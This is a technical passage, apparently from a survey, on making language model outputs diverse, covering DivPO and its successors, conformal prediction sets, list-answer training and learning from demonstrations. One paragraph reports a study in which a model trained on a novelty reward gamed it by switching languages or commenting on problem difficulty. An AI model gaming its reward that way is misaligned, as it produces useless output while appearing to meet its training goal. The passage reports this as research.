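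When a reward model supplies the preferences, trainers commonly sample several responses, choose the one with the highest score and reject the one with the lowest. DivPO also samples and scores a pool of responses, but it chooses the most unusual response from a high-scoring group and rejects the most common one from a low-scoring group. A setting called ρ defines these groups as the responses whose scores fall in the top and bottom ρ percent of the pool's score range.

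Suppose the bakery model's pool contains these six names.

| Name | Score | Model's probability |
|---|---|---|
| Golden Loaf | 10 | 0.30 |
| Morning Crumb | 9 | 0.15 |
| Rye and Shine | 7 | 0.05 |
| Flour Power (the shop next door) | 6 | 0.01 |
| Bakery Name | 2 | 0.20 |
| Loaf!!! | 0 | 0.04 |

With ρ = 10%, the top group contains the two names that score at least 9, and DivPO chooses the rarer one, "Morning Crumb". Only "Loaf!!!" scores 1 or less, so DivPO rejects it. With ρ = 30%, the cut-offs are 7 and 3. DivPO then chooses "Rye and Shine" and rejects "Bakery Name", which is more common than "Loaf!!!". With ρ = 0, it would pair "Golden Loaf" with "Loaf!!!", as ordinary DPO does.

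Lanchantin and colleagues tried three measures of how unusual a response is. The first is its probability under the model, as in the table. The second is how often its words appear in the other responses. For the third, a larger language model reads the list of responses and picks the most and least unusual. These measures can rank responses differently. For example, a strangely worded river metaphor may have a low probability, but a judge looking for new ideas might consider it ordinary.

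### Random personas

The first test used Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, which had named more than one persona in ten Astrid. The prompt asked for a random persona with a first name, a city of birth and an occupation, in a fixed format. A response earned 1 if the format was valid and 0 otherwise.

All valid personas therefore had the same reward, and Lanchantin and colleagues drew both the chosen and the rejected response from them. A valid persona could be rejected just because its name, city or occupation was common. The researchers also added pairs of valid and invalid responses to teach the model the format.

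They then sampled 10,000 personas from each model and divided the number of different names, cities or occupations by the number of valid personas. In the "online" versions below, the model kept generating new pairs as it trained.

| Model | Different first names | Different cities | Different occupations | Average | Valid format |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 30.5% | 13.8% | 27.9% | 24.1% | 45.5% |
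| Online DPO | 11.6% | 3.2% | 10.8% | 8.5% | 99.99% |
| Online DivPO, word frequency | 52.0% | 45.4% | 65.0% | 54.1% | 99.8% |

Lanchantin and colleagues describe DivPO's personas as 45.6% more diverse than online DPO's. That figure is the difference in percentage points between the two averages, and DivPO's average is more than six times online DPO's. The comparison with the original model understates DivPO's gain, because repeats become more likely as the number of valid personas grows. The percentages imply about 1,400 different first names from the original model and 5,200 from DivPO.

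Quality hardly changed as measured by the reward model ArmoRM, which scored the personas 0.141 on average both before training and after DivPO. But the training reward checked only the format, so an invented first name would have passed just as a real one would.

### Stories in five words

In the second test, models listed five words to use in a story with a given title. This made variety easy to count, since sixteen responses contain at most 80 different words. ArmoRM scored 100 responses to each of 5,000 training titles, and DivPO selected its pairs from those responses. ArmoRM also graded the trained models on 1,000 other titles. The table gives results for the version that measured unusualness by model probability.

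| Model | Different words in 16 responses | Win rate against original |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 47.8 | – |
| DPO | 31.1 | 83.5% |
| DivPO, ρ = 10% | 34.3 | 84.1% |
| DivPO, ρ = 20% | 44.4 | 75.9% |
| DivPO, ρ = 30% | 54.3 | 67.7% |
| DivPO, ρ = 50% | 72.1 | 39.7% |

The paper's headline 74.6% gain in story diversity over DPO was measured at ρ = 30%, where DivPO's win rate was almost 16 points lower than DPO's. At ρ = 10%, the two had about the same win rate, but DivPO used only 10% more distinct words than DPO. At ρ = 50%, DivPO used more than twice as many distinct words as DPO, but ArmoRM usually scored the original model's responses higher than DivPO's.

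Lanchantin and colleagues also tested two simpler alternatives, varying the original model's sampling temperature and varying the β used in DPO. Neither gave as much variety as DivPO at the same ArmoRM score.

The choice of measure also mattered. At ρ = 30%, the version that used word frequency produced about 44 different words and the version that used a language model judge produced about 42, both fewer than the original model.

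To produce full stories, the researchers had the original model write a paragraph from each set of five words. The stories based on DivPO's words at ρ = 30% contained 15% more distinct words than those based on DPO's, and their ArmoRM score was slightly lower. Much of the variety in the five words was lost in the stories.

### A boundary that moves with the pool

DivPO's boundary is relative to the best and worst responses in the pool. If six bakery names all score between 1 and 2 out of 10, the best of them still counts as good enough to be chosen. A trainer could prevent this by adding a fixed minimum score and skipping requests where no response reaches it.

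A strong pool has the opposite problem. Suppose six names score 10, 9.8, 9.5, 9.2, 9 and 0. With ρ = 30%, the first five can be chosen. If the last name had scored 8.9 instead of 0, the cut-offs would be about 9.67 and 9.23, so the names with 9.2 and 9 would become candidates for rejection even though their scores had not changed.

The boundary also reflects the reward model's errors, and choosing the rarest response can make them more harmful. In the first bakery pool, DivPO with ρ = 50% would choose "Flour Power" because the name is rare and the reward model's score doesn't account for the shop next door. Filtering would keep the name rare compared with the other accepted names, but DivPO trains the language model to produce it more often.

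*Forty Shades of Blue* calculates its threshold before training, using the scores of five of the original model's responses to each request. The threshold still depends on how well the original model did, but it stays fixed as the new model changes.

### Shorter responses

Selecting for unusual responses can also select for shorter ones. In *Diverse, not Short*, Deshpande, Ghose and colleagues (2025) tested a version of DivPO on five-sentence stories that had to include three given words. In the 3,000 training pairs the method selected, the chosen stories were on average 49.9 words shorter than the rejected ones.

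This happened because both selection measures favoured short stories. Deshpande and colleagues measured variety by entropy and quality by ArmoRM, and both scores tended to fall as stories got longer. They also kept the pairs with the largest difference in entropy, which probably widened the gap in length. Their version chose from the top quarter of ArmoRM scores instead of using ρ, so the original DivPO might shorten stories by a different amount. The problem couldn't have appeared in the five-word task, because that task fixed the length.

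The remedy, Diverse-NS, has the model write a story and then rewrite it with a new plot, new characters, a different opening and the same number of words. It keeps a pair only if the rewrite has higher entropy, a higher ArmoRM score than both the first version and the typical first draft, and a length within five words of the first version. The chosen stories were then only 1.35 words shorter on average.

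The table shows the average number of words in the models' stories before and after training.

| Model | Before | After DivPO | After Diverse-NS |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 123 | 111 | 139 |
| Olmo-2-7B | 74 | 62 | 84 |
| Olmo-2-13B | 86 | 72 | 101 |

Matching the lengths within each pair didn't keep the models' stories the same length. Deshpande and colleagues suspect that their data contained too many pairs of long stories.

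Four people judged which method's stories were more diverse, and they picked Diverse-NS over DivPO in 52% to 73% of comparisons, depending on the person. Length control may not explain the whole difference, because the instruction to rewrite the story also changed the training data. For Llama, Diverse-NS stories had a lower average ArmoRM score than DivPO stories (0.1405 compared with 0.1495).

### Breadth or a new bias?

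Preferring rare responses can even out a lopsided distribution. In the persona test, DivPO added rare names and brought the frequencies of the most common names closer together. Online training helps because a name that becomes common stops being chosen and may start being rejected. Offline training uses pairs from the original model throughout, so it can keep promoting a name that is no longer rare.

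For open-ended text, this correction has no natural stopping point, because there is nearly always a less likely way to write something. For the title "The Eyes of the World", 11 of DPO's 16 responses used "witness". DivPO's responses included "perspicacious", "maelstrom" and "ennui", but a reader who wanted a range of stories might not want difficult vocabulary in all of them.

Stories can also use unusual words and still be alike. Lanchantin and colleagues printed four DivPO stories titled "The City of Lost Sounds". Three open with "In the City of Lost Sounds", and all four are about a city full of echoes or whispers. *Rethinking Post-training Diversity Collapse*, a 2026 workshop paper, found that the openings and emotional arcs of stories still became less varied under training methods meant to preserve diversity.

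The problem is worse when the reward is easy to exploit. Li, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Jointly Reinforcing Diversity and Quality in Language Model Generations*, tried rewarding mathematics solutions for four-word sequences that appeared in no other solution in the group. The model often earned this reward by switching languages or commenting on how hard the problem was. Rewarding differences in meaning instead of wording doesn't always solve this. *Multi-LLM Systems Exhibit Robust Semantic Collapse* (2026) describes rewarding models in a long exchange for moving away from earlier meanings. Measured diversity rose, but the reward did not sustain useful variety.

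Solati Dehkordi and Lampos (2026), in *Improving Diversity in LLM Short Story Generation*, aim for even coverage instead of rarity. A language model labels each of ten stories with one of nine genres, one of three styles and one of three tones. The reward is highest when the stories are spread evenly over these categories and share few names. A story gets this reward only if it avoids basic flaws and passes at least two of three checks: that it follows the prompt, is complete and contains no commentary by the model.

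After this training, ten stories by Llama-3.1-8B covered 3.4 genres on average, up from 1.9. Part of the gain came from first training the model on more fiction. Without that step, the average was about 2.3. Aiming for even coverage of the categories has its own bias, because it treats a humorous story as no less desirable than a sombre one when the prompt is sad. It also can't reward differences that the categories leave out.

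### Later methods

Li and colleagues, some of whom had worked on DivPO, replaced its preference pairs with a graded reward. Their method, DARLING, multiplies a response's quality score by the share of the other responses that differ from it in meaning. They trained Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on 10,000 chat requests. To evaluate it, they measured diversity by counting the different answers among ten responses on NoveltyBench, and quality by the win rate on AlpacaEval, a test of general instructions judged by GPT-4o.

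| Training | Different answers in ten | Win rate |
|---|---|---|
| None | 5.28 | 31.9% |
| GRPO | 2.08 | 48.7% |
| DivPO | 4.34 | 43.5% |
| DARLING | 5.49 | 55.2% |

DivPO preserved much more variety than GRPO, but it did not match the original model's variety here, although it had in the persona test. DARLING did better on both measures, but it has no minimum standard for quality. A response with a quality of 0.4 that differs from all seven others therefore scores 0.4, which is higher than the 0.26 for a response with a quality of 0.9 that differs from only two.

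Other successors also reward variety. *Modifying Large Language Model Post-Training for Diverse Creative Writing* (Chung, Padmakumar and colleagues, 2025) gives a training pair more weight the more its chosen response differs from the other responses. *Creative Preference Optimization* (Ismayilzada, Laverghetta and colleagues, 2025) adds weights for novelty, surprise and quality. *Post-training Large Language Models for Diverse High-Quality Responses* (Chen, Chakraborty and colleagues, 2026) rewards a group of responses for how widely their meanings vary.

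Solati Dehkordi and Lampos compared their method with two of these. Human raters gave its sets of stories 3.87 out of 5 for diversity, compared with 2.95 for Chung and colleagues' method and 2.82 for Chen and colleagues'. Stories from Chung and colleagues' method scored only 1.79 for quality, compared with 4.02 for the new method, and fewer than 2% of them were complete in the automatic tests.

By late 2026, DivPO had become mainly a baseline for newer methods. *Forty Shades of Blue* compared it with a method that rewards a response for differing from its nearest neighbour, but only if the response is above the fixed threshold. On open-ended chat requests, the effective number of different responses was 1.83 for the original Qwen3-8B, 2.86 after DivPO and 4.40 with the new method. When the researchers rewarded diversity alone, the model's accuracy on general tests collapsed in the setting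 meant to produce varied answers. Each of these comparisons comes from the developers of a competing method, who trained DivPO themselves. *Creative Priming* (November 2026) instead uses a baseline that multiplies quality by diversity, as DARLING does.

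## Returning a set of candidate responses instead of one

DivPO and its successors change which single response a user is likely to get. A system can also return several responses to one request and let the user choose. This is called set-valued prediction. Its best-known form, conformal prediction, is meant for questions that have a right answer, and aims to return enough candidates to include that answer with a chosen probability.

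### Calibrating a set on held-out examples

Suppose an app identifies bread from photographs by giving each kind of bread a probability. The probabilities may be unreliable, so the developer tests the app on nine held-out photographs, which it did not see in training. For each one, the developer records a nonconformity score, here 1 minus the probability that the app gave to the correct bread. From lowest to highest, the scores are

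0.05, 0.10, 0.15, 0.20, 0.30, 0.45, 0.60, 0.70, 0.95.

The developer wants the returned set to contain the correct bread 80% of the time. With n held-out examples and an allowed error rate of ε, the threshold is the score in position (1 − ε)(n + 1), rounded up. Here that is 0.8 × 10 = 8, and the eighth score is 0.70. For a new photograph, the app returns every bread that would score 0.70 or less, meaning a probability of at least 0.30. If it gives rye 0.50, sourdough 0.35 and wholemeal 0.15, it returns rye and sourdough. If it gives rye 0.92, it returns only rye.

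This works because the new photograph's score, ranked with the other nine, is equally likely to take any of the ten places, ignoring ties. It therefore has an 8 in 10 chance of being among the eight lowest, which is exactly when the set contains the correct bread. The guarantee doesn't depend on how good the app is, although a worse app will have a higher threshold and return larger sets. It does require the new photographs to come from the same source as the held-out ones, so it no longer holds if customers start photographing cakes.

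The guarantee also holds only on average. If a fifth of the photographs show rye, the app could be wrong about rye every time and still reach 80%. With only nine examples, the developer can't usefully ask for 95%, because the rule then requires a tenth score when there are only nine, and the app has to return every bread it knows.

Language models choose each token from a finite list, so this method works directly for single tokens. Many systems use nucleus sampling, which draws the next token from the smallest group whose probabilities add up to some total p. Ravfogel, Goldberg and Goldberger (2023), in *Conformal Nucleus Sampling*, tested whether a group with p = 0.9 contained the next word of a Wikipedia sentence 90% of the time. The OPT models were overconfident, so their groups contained it less often than that, and the larger models were slightly more overconfident. Recalibrating p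 left the quality of the generated text about the same. *Conformal Prediction Sets for Next-Token Prediction in Large Language Models* (2025) continues this work. However, a guarantee for each token provides only a weak guarantee for a whole response. If each of 20 tokens independently had a 90% chance of being in its group, there would be only a 12% chance that all 20 were.

### Conformal Language Modeling

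Nobody can score every possible text, so the bread method can't be applied directly to whole responses. *Conformal Language Modeling* (Quach, Fisch and colleagues, 2023) instead calibrates a procedure for drawing responses. It starts with an admissibility test, which marks a response to a request as good enough or not and so defines an acceptable set. In the paper's experiments, the test compares the response with a human reference. New requests have no reference, so the system has to determine when it has probably drawn an admissible response.

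For each request, the system goes through these steps:

1. It draws a response from the language model.
2. It rejects the response if its quality score is too low or if its wording overlaps too much with a response already in the set. The quality score is the model's own probability for the response, adjusted for length.
3. If the response survives, the system adds it to the set and calculates a confidence score for the whole set. It stops if the score is high enough.
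4. Otherwise it draws again, up to a limit of 20 draws.

If every draw had a known 30% chance of being admissible, the chance of having no admissible response after k draws would be 0.7ᵏ, and sampling could stop at the seventh draw, when this first falls below 10%. But the chance of a draw being admissible is unknown and varies between requests, so Quach and colleagues decide when to stop using rough confidence scores, such as the highest quality score in the set or the sum of the scores, and use calibration to set how high these must be.

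The procedure has three thresholds, for quality, overlap and confidence. To calibrate them, the researchers test combinations on held-out requests and count the misses, which are sets with no admissible response. Suppose they allow a miss rate of 10%, and one combination misses on 4 of 100 requests. A combination with a true miss rate of 10% would do that well only 2.4% of the time, so they can accept this one at the 5% level. They could not accept it with five misses, because that probability would rise to 5.8%. If they tried many combinations, a bad one could pass by luck, so they test the most promising first and stop at the first failure. From the accepted combinations, they pick one that gives small sets and wastes few draws.

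The exact guarantee is

P[ P(the set contains an admissible response | calibration data) ≥ 1 − ε ] ≥ 1 − δ.

The inner probability is over new requests, and the outer one is over the held-out requests used for calibration. With ε = 0.1 and δ = 0.05, there is at least a 95% chance that calibration produces a system whose sets contain an admissible response for at least 90% of new requests. If no combination passes the test, the method returns no thresholds. The guarantee assumes independent requests from a fixed source, so it does not cover successive turns of a conversation.

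Quach and colleagues tried the method on three tasks.

| Task | Model | An admissible response |
|---|---|---|
| Reports on chest X-rays | A small image-to-text model | Gets the same labels for 14 conditions as the radiologist's report |
| News summaries | T5-XL | Scores at least 0.35 for wording shared with human summaries |
| Trivia questions | LLaMA-13B | Matches a reference answer exactly, ignoring articles, capitals and punctuation |

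Over 100 trials, the average miss rate never exceeded the target. For trivia questions, using the quality scores to decide when to stop gave sets that were, averaged across targets, less than half the size of those from drawing a fixed number of answers. For the two tasks with longer texts, drawing a fixed number gave sets of competitive size.

### What the guarantee leaves out

Only one response in the set has to be admissible. In one X-ray example, where the researchers asked for an admissible report just 30% of the time, the system returned three reports and only the third was admissible. A doctor would still have to work out which one to trust. Quach and colleagues' method helps somewhat by highlighting individual sentences, with a separately calibrated limit on how often any highlighted sentence is wrong.

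The set also doesn't have to cover the range of good responses. The overlap rule keeps out near-copies, but the guarantee requires only one admissible response, however many others exist, and calibration favours small sets. If a model gives usable bakery names 95% of the time, a single name satisfies a 90% guarantee, even though the baker might have preferred to see ten. Set size reflects doubt about whether the model has found a good answer, so requests with many good answers may get the smallest sets.

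Xu, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Geometry-Calibrated Conformal Abstention for Language Models*, argue that admissibility tests weaken the connection between the guarantee and real correctness, because incomplete or misleading responses can pass. The X-ray example supports them. Quach and colleagues acknowledge that the third report placed some scarring in the wrong lung, a mistake the 14 labels can't detect. The test for summaries looks even weaker, since a summary that names the wrong winner of an election could share nearly all its words with a correct one.

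A test that is too strict does less damage to the guarantee than one that is too lenient. Quach and colleagues prove that the guarantee still holds for the true standard if the calibration test never passes a response that the true standard would reject. Exact matching nearly meets this condition for trivia questions. For a poem, a test that strict would probably reject almost every response, and calibration would fail.

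Xu and colleagues prefer to have the model give one answer, or abstain when it seems uncertain. They derive a lower bound on how often the answers it gives are correct, and in their experiments these answers were correct 75% of the time on average across six datasets. But their method also needs a function that decides whether an answer matches the reference, so they still have to choose a good test.

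### When no sampled answer is right

Another limit is that no threshold can put an answer in the set if the model never produced it, and several methods from 2026 address this. *Set-Valued Prediction for Large Language Models with Feasibility-Aware Coverage Guarantees* (2026) estimates the lowest miss rate that a given number of samples allows. *MiRD* (2026) separates the risk that no admissible answer appears among the samples from the risk that filtering removes all the admissible ones.

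*Matchability-Aware Conformal Prediction for Open-Ended Language Model Generation* (Azizi, 2026), the newest of these studies, shows how severe the limit can be. Three small open models gave 50 answers to each question from six datasets, and a program grouped the answers by meaning. The sets were meant to contain the reference answer 90% of the time, but only two of the 18 combinations of model and dataset reached that target. In 16 of the 18, the sets contained the reference answer exactly as often as the 50 samples did, so better calibration could not have helped.

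The table gives some of the results for Qwen3-8B. The last column is for a simpler rule that nearly always returned a single answer.

| Dataset | Reference among the 50 samples | Reference in the set | Average answers in the set | Reference returned by the simpler rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TriviaQA | 81.1% | 81.1% | 1.82 | 77.8% |
| PopQA | 53.3% | 53.3% | 1.74 | 52.0% |
| SimpleQA | 36.7% | 36.7% | 1.77 | 32.7% |

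Returning a set gained only one to four percentage points over the simpler rule. Across all the datasets, the reference answer appeared among the samples for 66.0% of questions with the larger model, Qwen3-32B, compared with 61.1% with Qwen3-8B. Azizi also trained a classifier to predict from the question alone whether the reference answer would appear. The sets contained the reference answer for 74% of the questions the classifier selected, compared with 65% overall, but 74% is still well short of the target.

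*Conformal Language Modeling via Posterior Sampling* (Emmenegger, Olausson and colleagues, 2026) uses calibration to return a single response. A second model rates its confidence in each claim in a response, and the product of these ratings is the response's score. The system uses held-out examples to set the lowest acceptable score, then samples from the model filtered to responses that meet it.

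The system can also answer "I don't know", which has a starting probability of 10% and always passes. If a quarter of the model's own responses pass, the system says "I don't know" 0.1 / (0.1 + 0.9 × 0.25) = 31% of the time. If none pass, it always says "I don't know". Calibration keeps the average rate of responses with false claims below a chosen limit, counting "I don't know" as true. The exact guarantee applies when the system picks from a fixed batch of sampled responses, as it did in the experiments.

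Emmenegger and colleagues compared this method with an earlier conformal method that deletes doubtful claims from a response. On mathematics problems, deletion left many solutions incomplete once the target for factual accuracy reached 60%. Excluding the times it declined to answer, the new method gave more complete solutions as the target rose. But on biographies, a language model judge rated the earlier method's responses higher on average, because it gave refusals low ratings.

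### Training a model to list several answers

Sampling a reasoning model many times is expensive, and it often repeats itself. Puri, Damani and colleagues (2026), in *Reaching Beyond the Mode*, train a model to reason once and then list K different answers. The reward is the number of listed answers that are valid:

reward = 1[a₁ is valid] + … + 1[a_K is valid],

where each term is 1 if the answer is valid and 0 otherwise. A separate reward for format discourages repeats.

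What this reward favours depends on K and on N, the number of valid answers that exist:

- If K and N are both 1, it is the ordinary pass/fail reward.
- If N is 1 and K is larger, the model earns 1 for including the valid answer anywhere in its list. This is pass@k within a single response.
- If N is larger than K, any K different valid answers earn full marks.
- If N is larger than 1 but no larger than K, the best list contains every valid answer.

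When there are more valid answers than places on the list, the reward has the same gap as pass/fail rewards for single responses. With 100 acceptable bakery names and K = 3, 161,700 possible lists earn full marks, but the model could still give every baker the same three names.

In another version, the model also states its confidence in each answer, and the reward subtracts the average squared error of these confidences. Suppose the model lists tuberculosis with a confidence of 0.4 and pneumonia and bronchitis with 0.3 each, and only tuberculosis and pneumonia are valid. The penalty is (0.6² + 0.7² + 0.3²) / 3 = 0.31, which reduces the reward from 2 to 1.69.

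Puri and colleagues trained Qwen3-8B with K = 3 on three tasks. In the first, the model suggested diagnoses from a patient's symptoms, where several could be valid. In the second, it answered factual questions with some of the relevant text removed, so that one answer was right but hard to identify. In the third, it wrote short programs. The table compares three separate attempts by a model trained to give one answer, the same model when asked to list three, and a model trained to list three. Single-answer accuracy is measured on the first answer in a list, or on one of the separate attempts picked at random.

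| Task | Method | Correct answers per set | Single-answer accuracy | Tokens per set |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Diagnosis | Three separate attempts | 0.62 | 50% | 1,191 |
| | Asked to list three | 0.67 | 42% | 695 |
| | Trained to list three | 0.79 | 42% | 677 |
| Factual questions | Three separate attempts | 0.17 | 19% | 1,466 |
| | Asked to list three | 0.23 | 17% | 551 |
| | Trained to list three | 0.27 | 19% | 544 |
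| Programs | Three separate attempts | 0.98 | 29% | 512 |
| | Asked to list three | 0.95 | 35% | 695 |
| | Trained to list three | 1.35 | 49% | 235 |

Training models to list answers produced the most correct answers on every task. For diagnosis and factual questions, nearly all the token savings came from asking for a list, which needs no extra training. The first diagnosis on a list was less accurate than a single attempt, with or without the training, so a patient who wants only one diagnosis may do better with the single-answer model.

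The lists were also more varied. From 30 answers to each medical question, the model trained to list three produced about eight different diagnoses, and the single-answer model produced about four. For programs, Puri and colleagues counted two as different if their code had a different structure, which is a weak test. In their own example of three different programs for comparing the number of digits in two numbers, two convert both numbers to text and compare the lengths, and differ only in that one stores the text in a variable first.

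Unlike a conformal set, a trained list is not guaranteed to contain a valid answer. A developer could test lists of different lengths on held-out requests to measure how often they contain one. Learning theory deals with how many held-out requests such a test needs and how the number of attempts affects what a model can learn.

### Who draws from the list?

A person who receives a list can choose from it by taste. If another program receives the list with a probability for each item, it can pick one with an ordinary random number generator. The draw is difficult when the model has to make it itself, one response at a time.

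Arabi, Smith and Yadav (2026) found in *Sample What You Say* that models can describe a distribution correctly and still fail to sample from it. When told to flip a coin that lands heads 0.5% of the time, Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct, a very small model, gave heads a probability of 67.8%. Larger untrained models did no better across the distributions tested.

Reinforcement learning could correct this, but GRPO can't use a single score for how well a whole group of samples matches the target, because it learns nothing from a group with equal rewards. Arabi and colleagues therefore give each response its own reward,

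2 × (target probability of its outcome − share of the other responses with that outcome).

Suppose the target is to give three bakery names equally often, and a group of ten responses contains "Golden Loaf" six times, "Morning Crumb" three times and "Rye and Shine" once. For each "Golden Loaf", five of the other nine responses match, so the reward is 2 × (1/3 − 5/9) = −0.44. Each "Morning Crumb" gets a reward of 0.22, and "Rye and Shine" gets 0.67. The same formula would work for unequal targets, such as giving "Golden Loaf" half the time.

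After training, the model gave heads on the biased coin a probability of 4.1%, which is far closer to the target but still eight times too high. The table shows results for 100 distributions from families not in the training data. The sampling error is half the sum of the differences between the target probabilities and the observed frequencies, minus the error a perfect sampler would show by chance.

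| Method | Sampling error | General knowledge (MMLU) | Following instructions (IFEval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| No training | 0.589 | 58.4% | 51.2% |
| Best temperature for each target | 0.478 | 58.4% | 51.2% |
| Supervised training on the probabilities | 0.406 | 48.2% | 28.1% |
| The new reward | 0.376 | 58.3% | 52.8% |

The new reward removed just over a third of the error without harming the model's other abilities, while supervised training harmed them badly. The gains were larger on a more practical task. Given the distribution of a country's answers to a survey question, the model had to reply like a randomly chosen resident. Training on examples of this task and on draws of coloured balls from an urn removed 80% to 92% of the error on new examples of both, but lowered the model's MMLU score by 2.1 points. All these tasks have a finite list of outcomes. The researchers suggest extending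 the method to free text by measuring how similar responses are, but have not tested this.

For a more capable model, a prompt may be enough. *String Seed of Thought* (Misaki and Akiba, 2025) tells the model to write a random string and use it to make the choice. For three equally likely bakery names, the model might write "k7Q", add up the standard character codes (107 + 55 + 81 = 243), divide by 3 and pick the first name because the remainder is 0. For a coin that should land heads 30% of the time, it could divide the sum by 10 and answer "heads" if the remainder is 0, 1 or 2.

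Misaki and Akiba tested five models from 2024 and 2025, asking for 100 draws at a time and repeating each test ten times. The table shows how far the draws were from the target distribution, measured by Jensen–Shannon divergence multiplied by 1,000. The target for the coin is 30% heads, and the target for the nine-way choice is 36% for one option and 8% for each of the other eight.

| Sampler | Coin, ordinary prompt | Coin, random string | Nine-way choice, ordinary prompt | Nine-way choice, random string |
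|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 117.3 | 9.6 | 290.3 | 34.2 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 69.6 | 1.5 | 138.2 | 18.1 |

A random number generator scored 1.9 on the coin and 13.7 on the nine-way choice, so DeepSeek-R1 came close to random sampling. GPT-4o's 117.3 with the ordinary prompt is the score for answering "tails" every time. The method works less well with models below about 8 billion parameters, which may get the arithmetic wrong. It can also fail if a model uses only the first character of the string and tends to start its strings with the same character.

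The random string also helps when nobody has supplied a list. On NoveltyBench's prompts, it raised the number of different answers in eight responses by DeepSeek-R1 from 4.70 to 6.19, and the utility score from 5.17 to 5.92. Raising the temperature to 1.0 instead gave fewer different answers (5.57) but a slightly higher utility score (6.03). Misaki and Akiba found that the model usually wrote its own list of options and used the string to pick one. For creative requests, it more often wrote a template and used the string to fill in each part, which allows many more possible responses than a short list does.

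## Learning what is acceptable from examples alone

Most of the methods described so far need something to judge whether a response is good enough, such as a verifier, a rubric or a reward model. But a trainer may have only examples of good responses, which show part of the acceptable set but not where it ends. The examples may include only one answer to each question, unlike Duolingo's lists of acceptable translations.

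### One correct answer per question

In *Learning to Answer from Correct Demonstrations*, Joshi, Li and colleagues (2025) study a learner that sees some questions, each with one example of a correct answer, and then has to answer new ones. Any correct answer earns full marks. The learner doesn't know the boundary between correct and incorrect answers, but it has a finite list R of candidate boundaries, one of which is right.

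Language models usually learn from examples by maximum likelihood, choosing the model that gives the example answers the highest probability. Joshi and colleagues show how this can fail. Suppose the only question is what to name a bakery, and there are two candidate boundaries between acceptable and unacceptable names. The first accepts "Golden Loaf" and nine other names. The second accepts "Golden Loaf" and ten names that the first rejects. The second boundary is right, but the person supplying the examples always writes "Golden Loaf".

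Suppose also that the learner gives every name it considers acceptable the same probability. Each example then has a probability of 1/10 under the first boundary and 1/11 under the second, so maximum likelihood picks the first. The learner then gives ten names equally often, but only "Golden Loaf" is correct, so it is wrong 90% of the time. More examples increase the likelihood ratio in favour of the wrong boundary, which reaches (11/10)²⁰, or about 6.7 to 1, after 20 examples.

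The learner went wrong because it assumed the person sampled evenly. If it could fit any probabilities, it would copy "Golden Loaf" and be right. But a learner with that much freedom may get no guidance about new questions. Suppose one candidate boundary accepts only "no" to every question, another accepts both "yes" and "no", and the first is right. Every example fits both. A learner that says "no" to the questions it has seen and "yes" to all others therefore has the highest possible likelihood, and so does one that always says "no". A real network might well generalize the second way, but the likelihood doesn't favor it over the first.

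### An algorithm that hedges

Joshi and colleagues' alternative doesn't model how the person picks answers. It gives every candidate boundary a weight of 1, then goes through the questions one at a time:

1. It gives the answer with the most support, which is the total weight of the candidates that accept it.
2. It sees the example answer, but gets no mark for its own.
3. It sets the weight of every candidate that rejects the example to zero.
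4. It doubles the weight of every candidate that accepts the example but rejects the learner's answer.

Suppose candidates A, B, C and D each have weight 1. A, B and C accept "Golden Loaf", while C and D accept "Rye and Shine". The learner answers "Golden Loaf", which has the most support (3), but the example is "Rye and Shine". A and B drop to 0, C stays at 1 and D doubles to 2, so the total weight falls from 4 to 3. The total can never rise, because if the candidates that double had more weight than the ones that drop to 0, the example would have had more support than the learner's answer.

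The right boundary never drops to zero, and its weight doubles whenever the learner makes a mistake. After M mistakes its weight is 2ᴹ, which can't exceed the starting total |R|, the number of candidates. Therefore

M ≤ log₂|R|.

With 1,024 candidates, the learner makes at most ten mistakes, regardless of how many questions it faces or how many correct answers each has. Without the doubling step, it could make more than 500 mistakes on some lists of that size.

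To answer new questions after training, the learner picks a random point in its training and uses the weights it had then. If the examples were all correct, its error rate is at most ε, with probability at least 1 − δ, once the number of examples is of the order of

(log|R| + log(1/δ)) / ε.

Halving the target error doubles the number of examples needed, while squaring the number of candidate boundaries doubles only the first term. The method also works with graded rewards and imperfect examples, where the aim is to do nearly as well as the person who supplied the examples. The number of examples needed can then grow with 1/ε² instead of 1/ε.

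The logarithm helps less with large networks. If the boundary could be any network with a billion 32-bit parameters, log₂|R| could be as high as 32 billion. A direct implementation would also have to store a weight for every possible network, which Joshi and colleagues acknowledge is impractical.

The algorithm looks for one answer that is likely to be acceptable and doesn't try to cover the range of acceptable answers. Joshi and colleagues argue that one such answer is usually what users want. They also show that copying how a person samples answers can be much harder than giving an acceptable one. For example, if every answer to every question is acceptable, a learner needs no examples to give an acceptable answer. But if there are enough possible questions, it can't learn which answers a particular person would give to the ones it hasn't seen.

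### Allowing two attempts

Imperfect examples are much less of a problem if the learner may give two answers and only one has to be good. Suppose a question has two possible answers, only one of them correct, and the person who supplies the examples picks the correct one 52% of the time. A learner limited to one answer must work out which answer the person favours to come within one percentage point of that accuracy. Identifying the favoured answer correctly 95% of the time takes about 1,700 examples. If the person is right 50.2% of the time and the margin is 0.1 points, it takes about 170,000. A learner with two attempts can give both answers and needs no examples.

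Chakraborty and Ma (2026), in *The Statistical Benefits of Multiple Responses for Learning from Demonstrations*, prove that this advantage is general. When the examples may be imperfect, a learner with one attempt can need a number of examples that grows with 1/ε². For any number of attempts k from two upwards, the order is

(log|R| / log k + log(1/δ)) / ε.

Raising k from 2 attempts to 16 cuts the first term to a quarter. If the learner has to match the person under every candidate boundary at once, the 1/ε remains, but a larger k may no longer help.

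The comparison favours the learner because it matches the best of the learner's k answers against the person's single answer. The result is useful only if a user or verifier can identify the good answer. As with some set-level rewards, one good answer is enough, so a learner that is certain of one answer gains nothing by varying the others.

### Language generation in the limit

In 2024, Jon Kleinberg and Sendhil Mullainathan introduced a model in which the learner must keep finding new acceptable responses. *Density Measures for Language Generation* (Kleinberg and Wei, 2025) describes it as a game between a learner and an adversary. Both know a list of candidate languages, each an infinite set of strings. The adversary secretly chooses one as the target and shows the learner its strings one at a time, in any order, eventually showing all of them. After each one, the learner must produce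 a string that the adversary hasn't shown, and it succeeds if, from some point on, every string it produces is in the target. The target corresponds to the acceptable set, and there are no separate requests.

Numbers can stand in for strings. Suppose the candidates are:

- all the positive whole numbers
- candidate 1: the number 1 and all multiples of 10
- candidate 2: the numbers 1 and 2 and all multiples of 100
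- candidate 3: the numbers 1, 2 and 3 and all multiples of 1,000, and so on without end.

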